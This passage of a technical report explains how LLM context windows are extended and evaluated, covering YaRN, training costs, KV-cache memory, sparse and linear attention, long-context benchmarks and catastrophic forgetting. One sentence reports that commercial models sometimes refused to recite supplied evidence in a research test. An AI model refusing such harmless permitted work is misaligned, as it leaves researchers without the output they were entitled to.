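Training the model on longer text lengthens its context window slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps, the length LLaMA could use had grown only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

### Fitting new positions into the old range

Chen and colleagues' solution, position interpolation, is to shrink the position numbers until they fit the range the model already knows:

new position = old position × old window ÷ new window

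For a window that grows from 2,048 tokens to 4,096, every position is halved:

| Token's place in the text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position used for the rotation | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 500 | 2,000 |

The model was never trained on a position of 1.5, but the formula gives it an angle between those for positions 1 and 2, which the model was trained on. Chen and colleagues proved that attention scores at such in-between positions stay close to those on either side. Their upper limit on these scores is about 600 times smaller than the one for positions outside the old range.

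LLaMA stretched to 8,192 tokens this way had a loss below 3.0 before any further training. After 200 steps, its loss was lower than the original model's at 2,048 tokens. The full procedure took 1,000 steps, or about 0.5 billion tokens for a window of 8,192 and 4.3 billion for one of 32,768. With the larger window, the model's loss on books fell from 1.98 to 1.91 as its context grew from 2,048 tokens to 32,768. The stretched models did slightly worse than the originals on some short-text tests, because neighbouring tokens now had more similar positions.

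*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by slowing some pairs more than others. The fast pairs help a model tell which of two nearby tokens came first. They also passed through every possible angle many times during the original training, so a longer text doesn't produce angles the model hasn't seen. YaRN leaves a pair alone if it makes more than 32 full turns within the old window, slows it by the full amount if it makes less than one turn, and slows those in between by part of that amount. By this rule, 17 of LLaMA's 64 pairs keep their speed, 23 slow down fully and 24 slow down partly.

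YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a number above 1, which concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. For a window 16 times as long, this number is (0.1 × ln 16 + 1)², or about 1.63.

Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2's context window from 4,096 tokens to 131,072, training for 600 steps on about 2.5 billion tokens. They trained only on passages of 65,536 tokens, so the model had to extrapolate to use the second half of its window. They report that YaRN needs about a tenth as many tokens as earlier methods.

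A simpler alternative is to raise the 10,000 in the rotation formula, which greatly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly and barely affects the fast ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) raised this number from 500,000 to 10 million as it lengthened the window. The best value is hard to predict, so developers usually have to find it by trial.

Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *From 128K to 4M*, compared YaRN with raising the base, using the same billion tokens of training for each. On a set of artificial long-text tasks with inputs of up to 1 million tokens, YaRN averaged 80.2 and raising the base averaged 76.6. For inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, raising the base did slightly better.

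### What the extra training costs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours and extending the window from 4,096 tokens to 131,072 took 119,000:

119,000 ÷ 2,664,000 = 4.5 percent

DeepSeek extended the context window with YaRN, training for 1,000 steps at 32,768 tokens and another 1,000 at 131,072. At its report's price of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $238,000. Based on the batch sizes, the extension used about 126 billion tokens, or 0.85 percent of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Each token took about five times as much chip time as in pretraining, so a developer who counts only tokens will underestimate the cost of long-context training. The extra time went largely to attention, which had to compare each token with many more earlier ones.

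The share was below 1 percent for EngGPT2, and Xu and colleagues spent even less. They started from Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model with a window of about 128,000 tokens, and trained versions with windows of 1, 2 and 4 million. Training each version on a billion tokens took about 5, 6 and 13 hours, respectively, on 256 H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, each version cost between about $3,800 and $10,000. A further half-hour of training restored the model's ability to follow instructions. These figures cover only the last part of the extension, because Meta had already paid to extend the window to 128,000 tokens.

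Xu and colleagues also found that extending the window straight to 1 million tokens worked better than stopping at 512,000 on the way, given the same total number of training tokens. Most recent developers still extend the window in stages. Training on shorter sequences takes less compute per token, so a developer who plans to use hundreds of billions of tokens has good reason to do most of the training before the last stage.

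Extending the window did little damage to short-text performance in the better-documented cases. Xu and colleagues' three models averaged between 61.0 and 62.5 on five standard tests, compared with 61.5 for Llama 3.1. That comparison is imperfect because the later instruction training included a lot of mathematics and code, which could have hidden some decline. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on a pair of models called Metis-1.6, gives a more direct comparison. After 18 billion tokens of training on long documents, one model's average on seven short tasks fell from 62.7 to 62.2. Its loss at the end of 131,072-token documents fell from 5.7 to 1.5.

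Some developers spend far more:

- According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the first stage of going from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens took about 194 billion tokens. A second stage then repaired skills in mathematics, code and reasoning that the first can weaken.
- The team behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each.
- The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 900 billion tokens of training to reach a window of 1 million. That is about 8 percent of the 11 trillion that came before.

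Metis-1.6 reached a context window of 163,840 tokens with less than a tenth of the training that Instella-MoE used to reach 64,000, so window length explains little of the difference in training. The longer training stages also serve other purposes. Solar Open 2's long-context stage introduced examples of reasoning and of agents at work, and most of the tokens in Apertus's long-context stage came from the ordinary data mix used just before it.

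*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports training on about 600 billion tokens while widening the window to 256,000 tokens, but only about 31 billion of them came from sequences longer than 64,000. Most of the rest was ordinary training on shorter text, which keeps existing skills from fading and adds new ones. Nearly all of the 600 billion would probably have been useful even without a longer window.

Developers can also lengthen a context window without training on the new length. *TuringLLM* (2026) trains a model on up to 131,072 tokens and then changes the position encoding to accept about 512,000. This adds no training compute, but the advertised window includes lengths the model was never trained on.

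### The cost of filling the window

The training needed for a longer window is a one-time expense. The cost of using it returns with every long input.

A longer window takes more computation partly because attention compares tokens with one another, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. At 2,048 tokens, comparisons are a tiny share of GPT-3's computation. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, they would take nearly as much computation as everything else combined if GPT-3's window were 131,072 tokens, and seven times as much at about 1 million. FlashAttention speeds up the comparisons but doesn't reduce their number.

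Memory is the other part. When a model writes an answer, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so software saves them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again for each new token. Each layer has several attention heads, which are smaller copies of attention running side by side, and each head can have its own keys and values. The memory needed for each token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

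The factor of 2 accounts for the cache holding both a key and a value. For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2-byte numbers, the cache takes 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. An input of 131,072 tokens then needs 40 GiB, about half the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. With 64 key-value heads instead of 8, it would need 320 GiB. Each user with a different document needs a separate cache, and the chips must reread that cache for every token they generate.

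### Storing less for each token

Grouped-query attention reduces the number of sets of keys and values from 64 to 8. The model still has 64 heads that compute queries, but each group of eight heads shares one set. In multi-query attention, an earlier method from 2019, all the heads share a single set. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says that multi-query attention made longer windows practical but lowered quality, and that later designs recovered most of the loss.

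DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory by compressing the keys and values. In V3, a matrix shrinks each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 512, which the model caches. Other matrices rebuild the keys and values for all 128 heads from this shorter vector. The cache also holds a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the rotary position, the only part DeepSeek had to adjust with YaRN. The cache therefore stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 if it stored the keys and values for every head.

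The same formula gives the size of the cache for each design at 131,072 tokens, with 2-byte numbers:

| Design | Layers | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 separate key-value heads | 80 | 16,384 | 320 GiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | 80 | 2,048 | 40 GiB |
| Multi-query attention, 1 key-value head | 80 | 256 | 5 GiB |
| Latent attention, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 576 | 8.6 GiB |

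All four caches still grow in proportion to the input, and the model still compares every token with every earlier one. At 1 million tokens, even DeepSeek-V3's cache would take up nearly 70 GiB.

### Reading fewer tokens

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons because it compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version uses only nearby tokens, as half of the layers in OpenAI's gpt-oss models do. More complex versions choose tokens by their content.

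DeepSeek-V4 combines selection with a second kind of compression. Latent attention shortens each token's entry in the cache, and V4 also reduces the number of entries by merging those of several neighbouring tokens into one (*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference*, 2026). *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the arrangement in the smaller model, V4-Flash. In 21 of its layers, a small network that takes little compute, called an indexer, scores the merged entries, and attention reads only the 512 with the highest scores. Another 20 layers merge the entries 128 to 1 and read all of them, about 7,800 for an input of 1 million tokens. Recent tokens also stay available unmerged, so the model keeps the exact wording of the most recent text.

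*DeepSeek-V4* reports that at 1 million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10 percent and 7 percent. A Hugging Face article, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, estimates that V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of one with 8 grouped heads. In the 80-layer example above, this would cut the cache for a million tokens from 320 GiB to about 6 GiB. Cache and computation still grow with length, however. The indexer still has to scan the whole list, so the work rises with the square of the input length, though from a much lower starting point.

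Linear attention does remove it. Ordinary attention needs all the scores before it can turn them into weights. Linear attention drops that step, which lets each head add every token's key k and value v to a single table S:

S ← S + kvᵀ

A later token reads the table by multiplying the table by that token's query. With a head size of 128, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the input is. Ordinary attention stores that many numbers for every 64 tokens. The table therefore can't keep a million tokens in full detail, and a name or number that appeared once may become impossible to recover.

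Hybrid models try to avoid this by keeping ordinary attention in some layers and using linear attention in the others. If only one in eight layers of the 80-layer example kept its cache, the cache would shrink from 40 GiB to 5 GiB, plus a small fixed amount for the tables. The ordinary layers can still look up exact details, but there are fewer of them.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

Researchers still disagree about whether hybrids give up too much ability. The Chinese company MiniMax used a type of linear attention in its M1 model, then went back to full attention for M2 in October 2025, even though full attention takes a lot of compute in a model with 62 layers and about 230 billion parameters. MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it can clearly beat full attention in a commercial system. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3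 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the more efficient designs had damaged multi-hop reasoning, in which a model must connect clues from different parts of a document.

This deserves some weight because MiniMax had already built a large model with linear attention and had good reason to want the savings. It also suggests that a developer can miss the damage by running only easier tests. But it is one company's experience with particular designs and the software available at the time. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that readers had taken the announcement to mean efficient attention was dead, which MiniMax hadn't said. tscholak's team was building hybrids, so it had a stake in the question.

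MiniMax changed course again in May 2026, when it previewed sparse attention for M3, its next model. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) repeats the company's claim that M3 reads an input of 1 million tokens 9.7 times as fast and answers it 15.6 times as fast. These speed figures don't show whether M3 avoids the reasoning problems that kept MiniMax from using attention that takes less computation in M2.

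DeepSeek went further in the same direction with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), where the first two of the model's 40 layers attend only to nearby tokens and the rest use a newer form of compressed sparse attention. Sparse attention therefore has strong recent support among open models with very long windows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their leading models to show whether those models use it too.

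### What can be added to a finished model

Position interpolation and YaRN suit finished models well, because they change only the angles that encode position and leave every parameter in place. A few kinds of sparse attention are also easy to add. Xu and colleagues mention LM-Infinite, which lets each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text and a band of recent ones. This keeps the model stable on long inputs, but tokens can no longer attend directly to anything in between.

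Grouped-query and latent attention change the shape of the matrices that produce keys and values. A developer can convert an existing model, for example by averaging the keys and values of the heads in each group, but then has to train it further to recover the lost quality. Replacing ordinary attention with linear attention is a bigger change, because the remaining layers learned to work with attention that could look up any earlier token exactly.

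Developers who redesign a model often do most of the training again. The Solar Open 2 team copied the compatible part of its previous model's parameters into the new one, then trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained the two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. A developer can give an existing model a longer window for a few percent of its original training cost or less, but may have to wait for the next model to make that window cheap to use.

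## Whether models make use of a longer context window

A model's effective context is the length of input it can handle nearly as well as short input, and it is often much shorter than the advertised window. It also varies with the task, so a model may find a name anywhere in a long report but fail to combine facts from two of its chapters.

### From one planted sentence to harder tests

The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model about it. Leading models soon scored nearly perfectly, but later tests showed that these scores poorly predicted how well the models did on other tasks.

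*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives three reasons why the test is weak. The model needs only one sentence, however long the document is. That sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find. The task is also artificial, so it is a poor guide to real work. In addition, the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, and matching repeated words is one of the easiest tasks for attention.

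In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models did best when it was near the beginning or end. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse when the answer was in the middle than with no passages at all.

RULER, a 2024 test, added several hidden items, chains of variables that refer to one another, and questions about which words appear most often. Only about half of the models with advertised windows of 32,000 tokens or more did well at 32,000 tokens. Leading models later did so well on RULER's tasks on combining information that their scores no longer distinguished them, so Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced those tasks when they built *ATLAS*, a broader test.

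### Questions that share no words with the answer

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the words that the question repeated from the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and use that fact while searching the text.

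A model's effective length here is the longest input at which it keeps at least 85 percent of its score on short texts. GPT-4o scored 99.3 percent on short texts, so its threshold was 84.4 percent. It stayed above that at 8,000 tokens but not at 16,000, so its effective length was 8,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of its advertised window. At 32,000 tokens it scored 69.7 percent, and all but two of the models had lost more than half of their short-text scores.

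The models could make the connection in short texts, so the decline comes from the longer input. When the question shared words with the hidden sentence, their performance declined much less. Adding an irrelevant sentence that contained a word from the question made them perform worse. These results are good evidence that models rely heavily on matching words, though the tests stopped at 32,000 tokens and predate all the leading models of 2026.

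### Separating length from retrieval

A model that answers wrongly may have missed the relevant text, or found it and failed to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these failures in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. They kept the evidence in one piece at the beginning, where models find it most easily.

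In a separate run, each model had to recite the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, about as many as in the short version. Its accuracy at solving them still fell by 24.2 percent. In a simpler task, the model had to add three numbers from a list of 50. Within 7,000 tokens, its accuracy fell 59 points from 96 percent, while its recitation score fell only 8 points.

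Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens on every task, for both Llama and the other open model they tested, Mistral. They then masked the filler completely, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The two parts were still 30,000 positions apart, and accuracy (in percent) fell again:

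| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length by itself does harm, but their experiments support the more specific claim that length can hurt by moving the evidence farther from the question or by adding tokens that draw attention away. Both models use rotary position encoding, in which position affects attention only through the distance between tokens. If masked filler came before the evidence instead of after it, the model would therefore do almost the same calculation as with no filler.

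Masking the extra tokens isolates the effect of the distance between the evidence and the question. In another experiment, Du and colleagues isolated the effect of the extra tokens by putting the spaces first and the evidence right before the question. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Distance and extra tokens therefore each seem to lower accuracy on their own.

Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly and lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the same problems. The results for Anthropic's Claude are hard to trust, because two different tasks have identical scores at every length and a third shows a loss of 67.6 points. Du and colleagues didn't measure recitation for the commercial models, which sometimes refused to do it. The finding that accuracy falls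 despite perfect retrieval therefore comes from only two small open models.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the main problem is retrieval. It uses questions like the Dresden one with texts of up to 1 million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer. The two positions are compatible, because Du and colleagues made the evidence as easy to find as they could, whereas in ordinary documents it is often scattered or worded differently from the question.

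### How the leading models of 2026 score

Developers now mostly report a harder retrieval test called MRCR. The model reads a long conversation that contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. To do this, it has to keep track of the order of the requests as well as find the subject.

Scores at about 1 million tokens rose quickly in 2026. According to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, Anthropic reported 78.3 percent for its own Claude Opus 4.6 on the eight-item version of the test, compared with 36.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 25.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3 for Astra on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Astra scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. AnotherWrapper's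 *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m* (2026), which collects published scores, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.1 percent but omits Astra.

Comparisons across companies are less reliable than these precise numbers make them look. OpenAI reported the highest score from any reasoning setting and left the columns for Claude and Gemini blank. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) notes that in one of Anthropic's comparisons, the Claude scores came from internal tests at maximum reasoning, while the others came from an outside leaderboard. Progress may also be uneven between versions. CodingFleet, a software vendor, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 32.2 percent at 1 million tokens, far below Opus 4.6, but its blog is a secondary source and its explanation is vague.

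Huang and colleagues provide the broadest independent comparison. They tested 26 models at eight lengths from about 8,000 tokens to 1 million. The basic tasks were MRCR, combining scattered facts, and following links through a large network. The applied tasks included answering questions from many passages, learning from labelled examples, understanding code and remembering conversations. Each score is an average over all lengths up to a limit, with longer stretches counting for more:

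| Model | Basic tasks, up to 128,000 | Basic tasks, up to 1 million | Applied tasks, up to 128,000 | Applied tasks, up to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4 | 78.6 | 65.7 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 53.7 |

Huang and colleagues' results support Anthropic's (2026) description of Opus 4.6 as strong at reasoning over long inputs, since it has the best overall score up to 1 million tokens. However, its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 52 points in Anthropic's MRCR figures but 2 points in Huang and colleagues' overall score, and Gemini is slightly ahead on applied tasks.

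Both results could be accurate, because the developers' figure covers a single test near the limit of the window. In the outside test, Gemini's MRCR average was 85.0 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 for inputs of up to 1 million. Removing the shorter inputs from the second average leaves about 45 for inputs between 128,000 and 1 million tokens, which is consistent with a score of 25.9 at the far end of that range. Scoring also differs, since Huang and colleagues required an exact match, while OpenAI's standard method gives partial credit.

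Retrieval scores are a poor predictor of other skills. For inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the rank correlation between MRCR and code understanding across the 26 models was only 0.07. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. When the limit rose to 1 million tokens, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for learning from labelled examples stayed at 98.0, but its score for answering questions from many passages fell from 74.9 to 30.5. Some of the declines in the full list also occurred because the software cut out the middle of inputs that were too long for a model.

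*CorpusQA* (2026) tests reasoning over a whole collection of documents. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 82.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2. At 1 million tokens, Gemini fell to 50.7, and MiniMax's M1 scored 11.6. M1 uses linear attention, which MiniMax later moved away from. Its low score is consistent with the company's concern about linear attention and multi-step reasoning, but M1 and Gemini differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to linear attention. These models date from 2025, and no outside results on this test show whether Astra's gain in retrieval extends to this kind of reasoning.

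The best models can clearly use longer contexts than earlier ones could. If the developers' figures are right, they may now be able to retrieve one of several similar items across nearly all of a million-token window. But in the independent tests, they still do much worse at 1 million tokens than at 128,000 when a question depends on many parts of a text.

### Why longer inputs are harder

One explanation is that training data contains too few examples of tokens that are far apart. A document of L tokens contains only L − d pairs of tokens that are d apart. Even if every document fills the window, only a quarter of pairs are more than half a window apart, and only 1 percent are more than nine-tenths of a window apart. Most documents are much shorter than the window, which makes long distances rarer still.

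Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the distances without retraining. A method called STRING replaces the longest distances with shorter ones that the model met more often in training. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several such methods on the NoLiMa questions. With STRING, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 17.2 to 26.7 percent at 32,000 tokens but only from 36.7 to 38.0 percent at 4,000. The explanation predicts this larger gain at longer lengths. However, the model still scored well below its 4,000-token result, so unfamiliar distances probably aren't the whole problem. Du and colleagues' masking experiment also supports the explanation, because it changed only the distance.

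Attention also has to compete with more tokens. Suppose that the score of one relevant token exceeds the scores of n other tokens by Δ, and that those others all have the same score. The relevant token then gets this share of the attention weight:

share = e^Δ ÷ (e^Δ + n)

With Δ = 10, the relevant token's share is 73 percent among 8,000 other tokens, 15 percent among 128,000 and 2 percent among 1 million. To keep a 73 percent share among 1 million, its lead would have to grow by about 4.8. A model can learn to produce larger differences between scores, and YaRN's adjustment of the attention scores also enlarges them. Real models also have many attention heads, so the formula is better at showing that the share falls as the context grows than at showing how much it falls.

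The NoLiMa results fit this account. Without shared words, the relevant token's lead is probably smaller, so extra text should hurt more, as Modarressi and colleagues found. But competition can't explain why performance drops even with masked filler, which receives no attention. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) tests the effect more directly by deleting the lower-ranked tokens and measuring how many must remain for the model's loss to stay nearly unchanged. Its comparison of lengths stops at 2,048 tokens, far short of the lengths where users have trouble.

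The remaining explanation is that training does little to reward long-range skills. The next word usually depends mostly on the last few sentences, so a model can predict it well while making little use of distant text. When Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA's window, sixteen times as much context reduced its loss on books by less than 4 percent, which suggests that a model gains little in training from learning to use the extra text. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence is indirect. A proper test would vary how much training rewards long-range prediction while keeping the text and its length fixed.

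Training on longer inputs helps only up to a point. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares models pretrained with different windows and finds that intermediate lengths usually work best. Gains tend to level off or reverse once the training window is 10 to 100 times as long as the average test text. Models trained with longer windows did better on tests with longer texts, so developers may have to give up some performance on short text to improve on long text.

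In Huang and colleagues' comparison, models that write out their reasoning generally lost a smaller share of their overall score as the limit rose from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, but this may reflect other differences between newer and older models rather than the reasoning itself. Three of the models were tested both with and without reasoning, and two of them, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5, lost a larger share with it. Qwen3.5 lost 23 percent with reasoning and 20 percent without. Reasoning raised these models' scores at both limits but did not make them less sensitive to length.

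### Search, notes and summaries

A common reply is that models don't need to use a long window well, because software can choose what goes into it. A search tool can find relevant passages, and an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can keep notes or periodically replace its history with a summary. These methods work on a finished model and can handle more text than any window holds. *CorpusQA* relies on them for its collections of 4 million and 10 million tokens.

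Du and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model copied out the relevant evidence, then received only that copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. It also raised the score without filler from 70.6 to 76.2 percent, so some of the gain was unrelated to length. GPT-4o, which started from a much higher level, gained at most 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks. Du and colleagues say the method made the open models worse on RULER because they often failed to find the right evidence.

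*You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frequently compressing the history reduces leading models' accuracy little or not at all on a wide range of long tasks. It also finds that a token generated late in a long context can cost up to 7 times as much as an early one. If these results hold generally, a short window with good software would often be a better choice than a long one, even for a model that can use both.

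How software shortens the text greatly affects a model's scores. The comparison of position-encoding methods also includes LLMLingua-2, which deletes the tokens it rates least important. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it lowered the average NoLiMa score from 28.5 to 19.7 percent, and the score on a question-answering test from 79.6 to 51.0. An agent can choose what to keep based on its current task, but general compression happens before anyone knows which detail a question will need.

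OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in summaries. In Codex, its programming agent, a summary could leave out why an earlier fix had failed. With Astra, the company introduced notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and the model can search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. OpenAI doesn't report how much this improves results. But it built the feature for a model with nearly perfect retrieval scores, which suggests that even a very good context window doesn't replace notes and search on long projects.

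Search can also miss relevant text. A tool that looks for the word "Dresden" will miss the sentence about the Semper Opera House, just as many models did. Tools that search by meaning can do better, but no single passage can answer a question about how a character changes over a novel. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks, and it is often cited as a reason to keep inputs short. Chroma sells a search database, so it benefits from that conclusion, but the independent tests also support it.

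These aids let people work with long material without retraining the model, which supports the claim that a finished model is easy to build on. They are much weaker evidence that longer context itself is easy, because they work by giving the model less to read at once. The difference may hardly matter for work that people can break into smaller pieces. It matters most when the answer depends on connections across the whole text that nobody knew to look for.

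## Whether larger models are easier to change, and what finding improvements costs

Larger models could be easier to improve in two ways. They might need a smaller change to the network to learn a new skill, and learning it might do less damage to the skills they already have. There is some evidence for both, mostly from models much smaller than today's leading ones. But a developer still has to find the right change, and experiments on large models are expensive.

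### Steering a frozen model

Early evidence that larger models are easier to adapt came from Google. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) compared two ways of adapting T5, a family of transformers with up to 11 billion parameters, to eight tests of language understanding. Ordinary tuning adjusts every parameter. Prompt tuning freezes the model and trains only a short list of vectors placed before the text, like an instruction written in numbers instead of words.

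Prompt tuning did worse than ordinary tuning on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters the gap had disappeared, even though prompt tuning adjusted less than 1/20,000 as many parameters for each task.

The largest model was also the least sensitive to the training setup. It did well with a single trained vector, while most of the smaller ones needed about 20, and it did just as well when the vectors started from random values. T5 had originally learned to fill in missing passages, so Lester and colleagues normally gave it some extra next-token training first. Without this, the largest model still did well, but some mid-sized models scored zero on many tasks because they never learned to produce a permitted answer.

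This is good evidence that a large model needs less adjustment to do something it can almost do already. It is weaker evidence about teaching a model something new, because a few hundred thousand numbers can't hold much new knowledge. T5 also differs from GPT-style models because part of it reads the whole input in both directions.

### Do larger models forget less?

Further training can damage earlier abilities, as it did when developers trained text models on images alone. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) studied this mainly in networks that classify images. In one test, a pretrained network learned to tell apart five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, and then five others. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 percent of its accuracy on the first five, while one with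 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Larger pretrained networks forgot less, but size made little difference in networks trained from scratch.

Ramasesh and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments on language, but later work on language models mostly supports their findings. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) describes models that learned to translate between some pairs of languages and got worse at others. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion.

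In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 cases of further training, chosen to reflect common practice. Because gains can hide losses in an average score, they compared each model's answers to individual questions before and after the training, and subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would produce. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate and tended to be lower in larger models. This pattern did not hold when already tuned models received a large amount of reasoning training, and no single factor explained the results in those cases.

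Larger models may forget less partly because they change less. In most of their summaries, Harmon and colleagues report that larger models also turned fewer wrong answers into right ones after instruction training, but in one passage they report the opposite. They cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size. One possible reason is that a larger model has more knowledge to lose.

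Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula to the effect. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, trained them further on narrow kinds of text, and measured how much the loss on the original data rose:

rise in loss = A × D^β ÷ N^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens available, and A, E, α and β are constants that depend on the kind of text. For scientific papers, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the first term by about 5.5, and multiplying the number of new tokens by ten doubles it. With 30 million new tokens, the formula gives a rise of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest.

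Even so, forgetting can waste more compute in a large model. The largest of these models took about 600 times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest, so undoing 1 percent of its pretraining would waste about six times the compute used to pretrain the smallest.

### More parameters and more tokens

Developers usually train larger models on more text, and the extra text may make a model harder to change. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had published copies saved at many points during pretraining. Springer and colleagues gave each copy the same post-training, using the learning rate that worked best for that copy on the new task.

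Before post-training, the model kept improving as it was pretrained on more text, up to 3 trillion tokens. After post-training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on a test of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a version pretrained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion.

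To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their parameters. The noise did more damage to models pretrained for longer. Early on, more pretraining helps because a model improves faster than it becomes fragile. Past a certain point the fragility grows faster, so further pretraining leaves the model worse after any sizeable change to its parameters.

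The problem did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The larger model may have avoided the problem because of its size, or it may not have trained for long enough to show the effect.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both size and training length. It cites estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most 3 megabytes. Once a model is nearly full, it has to overwrite something old to learn something new.

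They tested this by teaching Spanish to models that had learned English. At a fixed size of 6 million parameters, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. Among models of different sizes pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, so the second comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of size, but both results are what one would expect if models have limited storage.

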